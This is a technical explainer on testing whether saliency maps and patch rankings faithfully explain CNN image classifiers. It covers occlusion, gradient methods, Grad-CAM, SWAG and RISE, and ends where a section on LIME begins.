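# Faithfulness of patch rankings and saliency maps that explain convolutional image classifiers

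## What a heat map claims about an image classifier, and what faithful means

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image classifier whose layers apply the same small filters at every position of the image. Given a photograph, it returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "cow" or "horse", and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The network gives no reasons for its scores, so researchers have developed methods that mark the parts of the image on which a score supposedly depended. Some methods produce a saliency map, which is a heat map with a number for every pixel or location. Others produce a patch ranking, which orders regions of the image from most to least important for one class. A doctor or engineer who acts on such an explanation needs it to be faithful, which means, roughly, that the network's output did depend on the marked parts and not on others.

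CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Since 2021, transformers "have taken over", according to *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course. Transformers cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. CNNs are still common in applied work. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues, 2026) lists crop disease diagnosis, weed identification and medical image analysis among their uses, and the four networks it tests are all designs from the mid-2010s.

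### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Li and colleagues use the example of a 32 × 32 image. A filter is a small block of weights, here 5 × 5 × 3. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant. The result tends to be large where the image resembles the pattern in the filter. The filter then moves one pixel along and the calculation repeats. A filter five pixels wide fits into a row of 32 pixels at 28 positions, so each filter produces a 28 × 28 grid, called a feature map, and six filters produce six feature maps.

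A step called ReLU then sets every negative number to zero. Without some step of this kind, a stack of convolutional layers would be equivalent to a single linear operation. The second layer applies ten filters of 5 × 5 × 6 to the six maps, just as the first layer applied its filters to the three colours, and produces ten maps of 24 × 24. Training adjusts the filters' weights until the network's labels match those on a large set of example images, so nobody designs the filters by hand. First-layer filters often come to respond to edges and contrasting colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

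Deeper filters can respond to larger structures because each number in a deep feature map draws on more of the image. The part of the image that can influence a given unit is its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width:

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

Here k is the width of a layer's filter and s is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Three layers of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1 have a receptive field 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels wide. Most CNNs also contain pooling layers, which replace each small block of a feature map, often 2 × 2, with its maximum or average. A 2 × 2 pooling layer has stride 2, so every later filter spans twice as many pixels. Adding one after the first of the three layers widens the receptive field from 7 pixels to 12.

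In a deep network, the receptive fields of the last layers can be as wide as the whole image. This matters for heat maps because a high value in the upper left of a late feature map does not prove that pixels in the upper left produced it. That they did is still a reasonable guess, because *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases influence within a receptive field follows a bell curve, so pixels near the centre count for far more than those at the edge.

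The final layers condense the last feature maps into one number per class, the class score or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If the logits are 5 for cow, 3 for horse and 1 for sheep, the probability of cow is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + e¹), or about 0.87. If blacking out a saddle lowers the horse logit from 3 to 1, the probability of cow rises to 0.96 although the cow logit is still 5. Explanations of the logit and the probability can therefore differ, so a method has to specify which one it explains.

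### What the marks can mean

Explanations of a class score come in three forms: a number for every pixel, a ranking of patches, or a small unordered set of patches. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes heat maps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others. Claims can be tested, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that an explanation does not by itself determine which claim to test.

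At its strongest, a heat map that assigns a number to each pixel can be read as predicting how much the score will change if that pixel changes. If ten pixels are each assigned 0.02, then removing all ten should lower the score by 0.2. This holds only if the contributions add up, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind much of the literature but do not endorse. There is no general reason to expect it to hold in networks with ReLU and max pooling layers. A patch ranking implies only that each patch matters more than the next, not how much more. A set of patches implies even less, and it is ambiguous. It can mean that the network needs these patches, or that these patches alone would have been enough.

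Adding up a map's values within each patch gives a ranking, and keeping the top few patches gives a set. Each step loses information, so a map can rank the patches correctly even when its values are wrong.

### The cow and the grass

Suppose a network labels a photograph "cow" because of the grass. A faithful heat map for that network lights up the grass and leaves the cow dark. Most people would prefer a map with a bright cow in it, but that map would misinform them about the network. Some real classifiers may work this way. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of a commercial labelling service on photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no cow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos,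 Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) interprets such failures as a sign that grass has become a shortcut, a cue that stands in for the animal as long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures. A few photographs cannot establish what that service relied on.

Jacovi and Goldberg call the two qualities faithfulness and plausibility. A faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", while plausibility is how convincing the interpretation is to people. They were writing about language models. A CNN's "reasoning" is the arithmetic described above, so its explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reports what the output depended on.

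Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also say a test of faithfulness should not use human labels of the right answer. For images, this rules out drawing a box around the cow and measuring how much of the heat falls inside. The faithful map of the grass network would score close to zero on that test. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

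They also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will always fail on some input. They think the useful question is how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

Background shortcuts do occur in practice. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) trained four CNNs on whole images from each of eight plant datasets, then tested them on 20 × 20 pixel patches from the corners and centre, most of which show soil, sky or the surface behind a leaf. On OpenSprayer, a weed dataset with two classes and a chance level of 50%, average accuracy fell from 93.4% on whole images to 70.2% on patches, and patch accuracy stayed above chance when both classes were equally frequent in the test. One or a few common classes mostly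 explain the 51.7% patch accuracy on DeepWeeds, where chance is 11.1%, because nearly all of the margin above chance disappeared once the nine classes were equally frequent. The paper also describes earlier cases, including a model that recognised horses by a watermark and CNNs that could identify almost perfectly which hospital a chest X-ray came from.

The OpenSprayer result shows that the networks can extract some information from the background when they receive little else, but not whether they needed the background when the whole plant was in view.

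### Enough, and needed

Both questions have standard formulas. Let x be the image, R the chosen part, and s the score (logit or probability) of the class being explained.

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

The formulas come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, and build on earlier work on text. The name "sufficiency" is a little awkward because a *low* value is good, meaning that the score hardly drops when only R remains. For comprehensiveness, a high value is good.

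Suppose the grass network gives "cow" a probability of 0.90 on the full photograph, 0.85 on the grass alone and 0.25 when the grass is removed. For the grass, sufficiency is then 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.65. If the probability is 0.30 on the animal alone and 0.88 when the animal is removed, sufficiency for the animal is 0.60 and comprehensiveness is 0.02. The map that marks the grass scores better on both measures, and calculating them doesn't require anyone to specify what a cow looks like.

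The two measures can also give different results. If there is a strip of grass on each side of the cow and the network needs only one of them, the left strip is sufficient, yet removing it changes nothing. If the network requires both horns and hooves, the horns are necessary but not sufficient. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so calling a set of patches "important" is too vague.

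Both scores also depend on the size of R. If R is the entire image, sufficiency is a perfect zero, and removing R leaves nothing to support the class. Comparisons are therefore fair only between parts of equal size. DeYoung and colleagues score a ranking by taking the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words in turn and averaging the results, and they report a random order for comparison. On film reviews, they compared attention weights, which a model computes internally to combine its words, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Attention was more plausible, agreeing better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME was more faithful as measured by comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random order). These results are for text, but neither formula is specific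 to words.

### A missing patch is a replaced patch

A sentence can lose a word and become shorter, but a convolutional network still needs a number at every position when part of an image is removed, so "x without R" always means x with something else in place of R. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods as different ways of simulating removal. Some set the missing values to zero or another default, and some blur the region. Others average the output over many plausible fillings, or train separate models that never receive the missing part.

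The score can then drop because the patch is gone or because of what replaced it. A black square on a pasture is a new object with four sharp edges, and many first-layer filters respond to edges. The problem is worse for sufficiency, because if R covers a tenth of the image, the other nine tenths are filler. In the experiment with 20 × 20 patches, Dalal and colleagues avoided filler by enlarging each patch to the full input size, at least 224 × 224 pixels. But a patch of soil enlarged elevenfold is also unlike anything in the training images. Both formulas therefore depend on a replacement value that they don't specify, and changing it can change the score of the same ranking.

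### Explanations after the fact and explanations by design

Most saliency maps are post-hoc, meaning that the method computes them from a finished network without changing it. Such a map is a reconstruction of how the network reached its output, so it can be wrong even when the network works well. The alternative is to build a classifier whose structure supplies the explanation, for instance one that scores each patch separately and adds up the scores. If the receptive fields end at the border of the patch, nothing outside the patch can affect its score, and the list of scores gives each patch's exact contribution to the output.

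DeYoung and colleagues treat a comparable design for text as faithful by construction. One model picks out a snippet, and a second model classifies the text from that snippet alone. The guarantee covers only the second model's input and doesn't explain why the first model chose that snippet.

Jacovi and Goldberg are warier of models described as "inherently interpretable". They treat that description as a claim that still needs to be verified, and they cite attention weights, which had that reputation among language researchers until several studies cast doubt on it. They want such models tested in the same way as post-hoc methods.

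## Gradient maps and Grad-CAM, checked against masking one patch at a time

The most direct way to rank the patches of an image is to cover them one at a time and measure how far the class score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with a CNN they had trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. To test whether the network found the object or just used its surroundings, they slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The resulting grid of values is an occlusion map.

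When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was still visible. On a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to some lettering, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network is therefore a poor guide to what the class probability depends on.

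An occlusion map shows the comprehensiveness of each patch on its own, so if the network needs only one of the two strips of grass beside the cow, the map stays blank over both. The map also depends on what fills the masked patch. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixels instead of grey, but these are hardly more natural. Occlusion is also slow, because the network has to run once for every position. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues took 368 seconds to make occlusion maps for 100 images, and 0.78 seconds to make gradient maps.

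### One derivative per pixel

Gradient maps come from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If a class score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A CNN is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image x₀ it behaves roughly like one:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + Σᵢ gᵢ · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x₀

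The gradient gᵢ is the rate at which the score S changes as pixel i changes. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, produces all of them in one backward pass. A colour pixel has three gradients, one per colour, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value and rank the pixels by it. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a pixel that counts against "cow" can be as bright in the map as one that counts for it.

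A pixel's gradient describes how the score responds to a tiny change in that pixel while all the others stay fixed, whereas occlusion makes a large change to hundreds of pixels at once. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradients would be enough to calculate the effect of occlusion. For a CNN they aren't, and an estimate based on them is least accurate when the score has levelled off.

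### When the score has levelled off

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a function's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, setting x to 0, as occlusion would, lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient is 0, which wrongly suggests that x is irrelevant. A CNN that already gives "cow" a probability near 1 may be in the same state, called saturation, where a small change to any one pixel barely affects the output even though the pixels together affect it greatly.

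Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, xᵢ · gᵢ. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. The method doesn't help with saturation, because when the gradient is 0, the product is 0 whatever the pixel's value.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, does help. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and blends it into the photograph in small steps. At each step it computes the gradients. It then averages them for each pixel and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and in the baseline:

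IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations replace the integral. On the way from x = 0 to x = 2 in the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. This always works out, because integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

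Completeness is weaker than it sounds. It fixes the total for the whole image but not for any part of it. Three small functions, with a baseline of 0 for every input, show how far the methods can diverge:

| Function and input | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Drop when one input is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
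| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) represents the two strips of grass. Integrated gradients give each strip half the credit, although removing either one alone doesn't change the output. The output of min(x₁, x₂) depends on both inputs, but integrated gradients give the second no credit. Occlusion gives credit to both, with values that add up to twice the output. A method that averages over every order of adding the inputs would give each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

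*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) relies on axioms because it found no experiment that could distinguish a bad explanation from a misbehaving network or from the side effects of altering the image. It proves that, among methods that accumulate gradients along a single path from a baseline to the image, only the one that follows a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

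A black baseline makes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ zero for every black pixel, so the black patches of a Friesian cow get no credit whatever the network does with them. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) still list the baseline, the path and saturation among the method's unsolved problems. Saturation is a problem because the score often changes early on the path and then levels off, so the remaining steps contribute mostly noise. When they removed and restored pixels by blurring, the best of ten existing methods was BlurIG, which integrates from a blurred image to a sharp one. They suspect that BlurIG had an advantage because the test also used blurring.

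### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass rather than the path. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the difference lies in the ReLU steps. Suppose three ReLU units receive inputs of 2, −1 and 3 on the forward pass, and gradients of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6 from the layer above on the backward pass.

- Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient of the unit whose input was negative and passes on 0.5, 0 and −0.6.
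- The deconvnet, an older method by Zeiler and Fergus, blocks negative gradients instead and passes on 0.5, 0.4 and 0.
- Guided backpropagation does both and passes on 0.5, 0 and 0.

The resulting maps are crisp, but they no longer show the gradient of the score, and they omit everything that counts against the class. They also depend surprisingly little on the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the "cat" and "dog" maps are nearly identical. In later tests, such maps changed little even when random numbers replaced the weights of the network's upper layers.

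### Grad-CAM by hand

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. It extends an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that average each of their last feature maps to a single number and feed those numbers into a weighted sum. If Aₖ is feature map k, wₖ its weight for the class and Z the number of cells in a map, the score is, apart from a constant:

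S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σ_cells Aₖ(cell) = (1/Z) · Σ_cells [Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(cell)]

The bracket on the right is the CAM map. Its values are exact contributions of the cells to the score. Networks with further layers in between have no such weights wₖ, so Selvaraju and colleagues use the average gradient of the logit over each feature map:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ_cells ∂S/∂Aₖ(cell)

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

Here is the calculation for two 2 × 2 feature maps with made-up numbers:

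| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| Gradients for map 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | α₁ = 0.5 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Gradients for map 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | α₂ = −0.5 |
| 0.5 × map 1 − 0.5 × map 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | |
| Grad-CAM, after ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | |

Grad-CAM ranks the top left cell first, although both gradients there are zero and a small change in that cell would not move the logit. This happens because averaging applies a share of the bottom left cell's gradient to every cell. HiResCAM, a variant from 2020, multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which reverses the order by giving the bottom left cell 4 and the top left cell 0.

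Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) prove in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that Grad-CAM's uniform weighting approximates the gradients no better than the best single spatial pattern, and worse unless that pattern is itself uniform. This objection doesn't apply when the layer feeds directly into average pooling, as the last block of a ResNet does, because every cell of a feature map then has the same gradient and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same result. It does apply to VGG-16, an older CNN with several layers after the last feature maps, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for many of their experiments.

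Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes cells that count against the class. Without it, the error in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. This error was measured against boxes drawn by people, a kind of evidence that Jacovi and Goldberg rule out for faithfulness.

A better argument for Grad-CAM comes from a network that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell doctors from nurses, using images from a search engine. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the sexes and retrained the network, its accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps had highlighted a cue that the network used, though counting the men and women in the training images would have raised the same suspicion.

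In a more ambiguous case from the same paper, imperceptible changes to an image made VGG-16 assign a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and about 10⁻²⁰ to "boxer". Grad-CAM for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The researchers interpret this as robustness to adversarial noise, but a user who saw only that map could not tell that the network had given "boxer" almost no probability.

### Forty-nine values for fifty thousand pixels

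For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the last feature maps of VGG-16 have 14 × 14 cells, and those of ResNet-50, a common later design, have 7 × 7. A Grad-CAM map for ResNet-50 therefore contains 49 values, which software stretches over 50,176 pixels by bilinear interpolation. The interpolated values don't correspond to anything in the network. In the worked example, a pixel halfway between the centres of the two upper cells would get 1, the average of 2 and 0, and the middle of the picture would get 0.625.

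Stretching the map assumes that importance changes smoothly from one cell to the next. It also assumes that a cell's value applies to the pixels at the same relative position, which may not hold because receptive fields are wide.

Coarseness matters most for small objects. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues calculate that an object should cover at least about four cells for a map's peak to land inside it reliably. In their brain scans, pituitary tumours covered 0.9 cells of an 8 × 8 grid on average, and Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of images. For meningiomas, which covered three cells, it did so in 46.9% of images. The network may have used tissue outside the tumour, so a low score does not prove that a map is unfaithful. But no map with one value per cell could have marked a pituitary tumour precisely.

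Recent variants of CAM are mostly meant to sharpen the map. Winsor-CAM (2026) combines Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers and clips extreme values. PCG-CAM (2025) replaces the average gradient with a projection onto the gradients' main spatial pattern. SVD-Fusion CAM keeps a separate weight for every cell and adds a second, finer layer, which raised its hit rate on pituitary tumours from 7.3% to 27.7%.

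The gains in faithfulness are much smaller. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues removed pixels from 180 everyday photographs, most important first, and measured the area under the curve of the class probability, where lower is better. HiResCAM, a method from 2020, scored best at 0.341, followed by SVD-Fusion CAM at 0.349, Grad-CAM at 0.361 and PCG-CAM at 0.399. The strongest spatial pattern holds only 30–35% of the gradients' energy (the sum of their squares), yet maps built from a few such patterns located objects better than maps built from the full gradients. A map can therefore become better at locating a tumour while representing the gradients less exactly.

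### How well Grad-CAM agrees with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the reference for measuring faithfulness separately from how convincing the maps looked. They masked patches in 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of everyday scenes, and recorded the change in the classifier's score to make an occlusion map for each photograph. They then calculated the rank correlation between the occlusion map and each method's map. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two maps had the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated.

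| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP (sends probabilities rather than gradients back through the network) | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than all existing methods. Its maps do correlate better with the masking results than those of the other methods tested, but the correlation is only 0.254. If the coefficient is Spearman's, the usual choice, one ranking accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other. Someone who used a Grad-CAM map to predict which patches would lower the network's score most when masked would often be wrong.

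The comparison did not include a trivial map, such as a bright spot in the middle of the picture, which might have done quite well. In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues deleted pixels in order of their distance from the centre. On ResNet-50, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.177, against 0.303 for distance from a random point and 0.142 for Grad-CAM. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, which may explain some of the correlation with occlusion.

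Other things lower the correlation without making Grad-CAM unfaithful. Its ReLU sets large areas to zero, so they tie in the ranking while the occlusion map still orders them. Mask size also matters, but the description of the experiment doesn't give it. In their appendix, Selvaraju and colleagues compare masks from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and prefer 35 × 35 for its appearance, as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

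There is also reason to doubt occlusion as a reference. Muzellec and colleagues scored methods on ResNet-50 by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, which tracks the probability as pixels are added back to a blank image. Grad-CAM scored 0.31, well above occlusion at 0.20, which barely beat plain gradients at 0.18. This is probably because deletion and insertion change many patches together, while occlusion tests each patch with all the others in place.

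An occlusion map directly measures how much covering a single patch lowers the score, for a given filler and patch size, so it is a good reference for that effect. It can't show which patches matter in combination, so a low correlation with it counts against Grad-CAM only if a user reads the Grad-CAM map as a prediction of single-patch effects.

### Why gradients look noisy

Plain gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. Muzellec and colleagues attribute much of this to max pooling. When a layer keeps only the largest of four numbers, the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that number's position and nothing to the other three. A gradient of 0.8 becomes 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, whereas average pooling would give 0.2 to each. Across the image, this produces a checkerboard of abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, known as high frequencies. Layers whose filters move more than one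 pixel at a time add to the effect.

To check the explanation, they followed the gradients back through ResNet-50 and found a jump in high frequencies at each max-pooling step. An untrained network showed a similar pattern, so training was not the cause. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, the high frequencies clearly decreased.

The dots are still correct derivatives, so calling them noise needs justification. Muzellec and colleagues used the gradients to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image, and found that removing the gradients' high frequencies hardly increased the prediction error. Their method, FORGrad, removes these frequencies before making the map. It raised the insertion-minus-deletion score from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain gradients and from 0.24 to 0.31 for integrated gradients.

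Those gains should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers chose the filter's strength to maximise the same score, although on different images. For plain gradients, a second measure went from 0.40 to 0.39. It is the correlation between the importance of random sets of pixels and the drop in the classifier's score when those sets are removed. The researchers argue that this measure favours high frequencies. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) repeats the diagnosis about pooling and includes FORGrad among the gradient methods it compares.

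### From dots to ranked patches

Averaging over patches is another way to smooth a gradient map, and it produces a patch ranking directly. SWAG, the method of Hartley and colleagues, first computes a guided backpropagation map and keeps the largest absolute value across the three colours of each pixel. It then divides the photograph into about 300 superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour, and gives each superpixel the average of the values inside it:

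Eᵢ = (1/|Rᵢ|) · Σ M(pixel), over all pixels in superpixel Rᵢ

Here M is the pixel map and |Rᵢ| is the number of pixels in region Rᵢ. Sorting the regions by Eᵢ gives the ranking. Producing the ranking takes 0.18 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 4.76 seconds for LIME, which has to run the network about a thousand times.

On ImageNet, SWAG had a lower area under the deletion curve than LIME (0.119 against 0.125 on ResNet-50). The researchers also fed other pixel maps into the same superpixels. Lower values are better:

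| What ranks the pixels or regions | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, single pixels | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| Guided backpropagation, averaged over superpixels (SWAG) | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| Plain gradients, averaged over superpixels | 0.134 | 0.190 |
| Edge detector, averaged over superpixels | 0.154 | 0.188 |
| Random noise, averaged over superpixels | 0.170 | 0.210 |
| Distance from the centre, no superpixels | 0.153 | 0.177 |

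On ResNet-50, plain gradients did no better than an edge detector with no access to the network, and did worse than ranking patches by distance from the centre. Averaging does not help when a map's values carry little information about regions. SWAG's success depends on guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change when the weights in the upper layers are randomized. A good deletion score is therefore not enough to show that the ranking reflects what the network learned.

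The single-pixel map did worst of four rankings in a test with retraining, although it looks best in the table. Hartley and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from all the images in a dataset of dog breeds, trained a new ResNet-50 on what was left, and measured how far its accuracy fell as they removed more. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.320 for SWAG, 0.344 for Grad-CAM, 0.393 for distance from the centre and 0.435 for the single-pixel map, where lower is again better. They describe the pixel gradients as "overly precise". Plausibly, deleting scattered pixels disrupts a trained network but leaves neighbouring pixels from which a new one can learn the same pattern.

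## RISE and the deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test used to score SWAG and Grad-CAM was first applied to handwritten digits. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015) used it to check a new method of making heat maps without relying on how the maps looked. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share of the score among that unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the pixel values add up, at least approximately, to the class score.

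The digits came from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images in which nearly every pixel is black or white. With black coded as 1 and white as −1, multiplying a pixel by −1 flips it. Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels with the highest LRP values first and recorded the network's score for the correct digit. The score fell fast, but it fell much more slowly when they started with the pixels whose LRP values were closest to zero.

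Some of the high values were on blank paper. Flipping those pixels turned a 3 into an 8, because the gap on the left of a 3 helps distinguish it from an 8. A test that compared the map with the ink would have counted those pixels as mistakes.

Pixel flipping works on images of digits because they have only two colours. Bach and colleagues warned that photographs might need a different mask for each category, since a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

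### From pixels to regions

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They define a heat map as an ordered list of locations, and replace a 9 × 9 pixel square at each location with random noise, most important first. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and f is the class score, the result is the area over the perturbation curve:

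AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L, averaged over all images

A larger area is better. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they were not interested in how a map ordered the unimportant regions. On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, LRP had the largest area and the deconvnet came second. On one dataset, plain gradients did worse than a random order.

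Bach was an author of both the paper that introduced LRP and the paper that introduced the test, so LRP scored best on a test designed by the group that invented it. RISE likewise scored best on the deletion and insertion metrics, which were introduced in the same paper as RISE.

### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation; Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) explains a classifier using only its inputs and outputs. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" marked the only black sheep.

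The method darkens random parts of the photograph thousands of times and keeps track of which parts were visible when the score was high. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each round has four steps:

1. Fill a 7 × 7 grid with zeros and ones, each with probability ½.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation. Each cell becomes 32 pixels wide, with soft edges.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window, shifted by a random number of pixels in both directions, so that the cells do not always cover the same places.
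4. Multiply the photograph by this mask and record the class probability.

Switching each pixel on or off independently would allow 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ masks, far too many to sample well, and a slight change in such a mask could change the score a lot. Masks enlarged from the small grid have only 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, and their soft edges add no sharp outlines to the picture.

The importance of a pixel λ is the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

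S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here I is the image, M is a random mask and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. Written as a sum over all possible masks m, this is

S(λ) = 1/P[M(λ) = 1] · Σₘ f(I ⊙ m) · m(λ) · P[M = m]

because the factor m(λ) removes every mask that hides the pixel. Nobody can run the network on all the masks, so RISE draws N of them at random and estimates the sum:

S(λ) ≈ 1/(E[M] · N) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

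The finished map is therefore the sum of the masks, each weighted by the class probability for its masked image. Interpolation leaves some mask values between 0 and 1, so a half-darkened pixel receives half of that mask's weight.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by experiment. Each mask requires a run of the network. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports that RISE took about a thousand times as long on ResNet50 as Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Even with this many masks, sampling error leaves blotches in the background of some maps.

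RISE and occlusion both hide parts of the image, but they measure different things. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, write u(S) for the score when only the patches in S are visible, and D for the set of all patches. Then the value of patch i is:

- for occlusion, u(D) − u(D without i)
- for RISE, the average of u(S) over random sets S that contain i

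RISE evaluates each patch with about half of the others masked, so unlike occlusion it can detect a patch whose evidence also appears elsewhere. A patch that has no effect on the network's output gets the average score over all masks rather than zero, so RISE's values are not contributions.

### LIME

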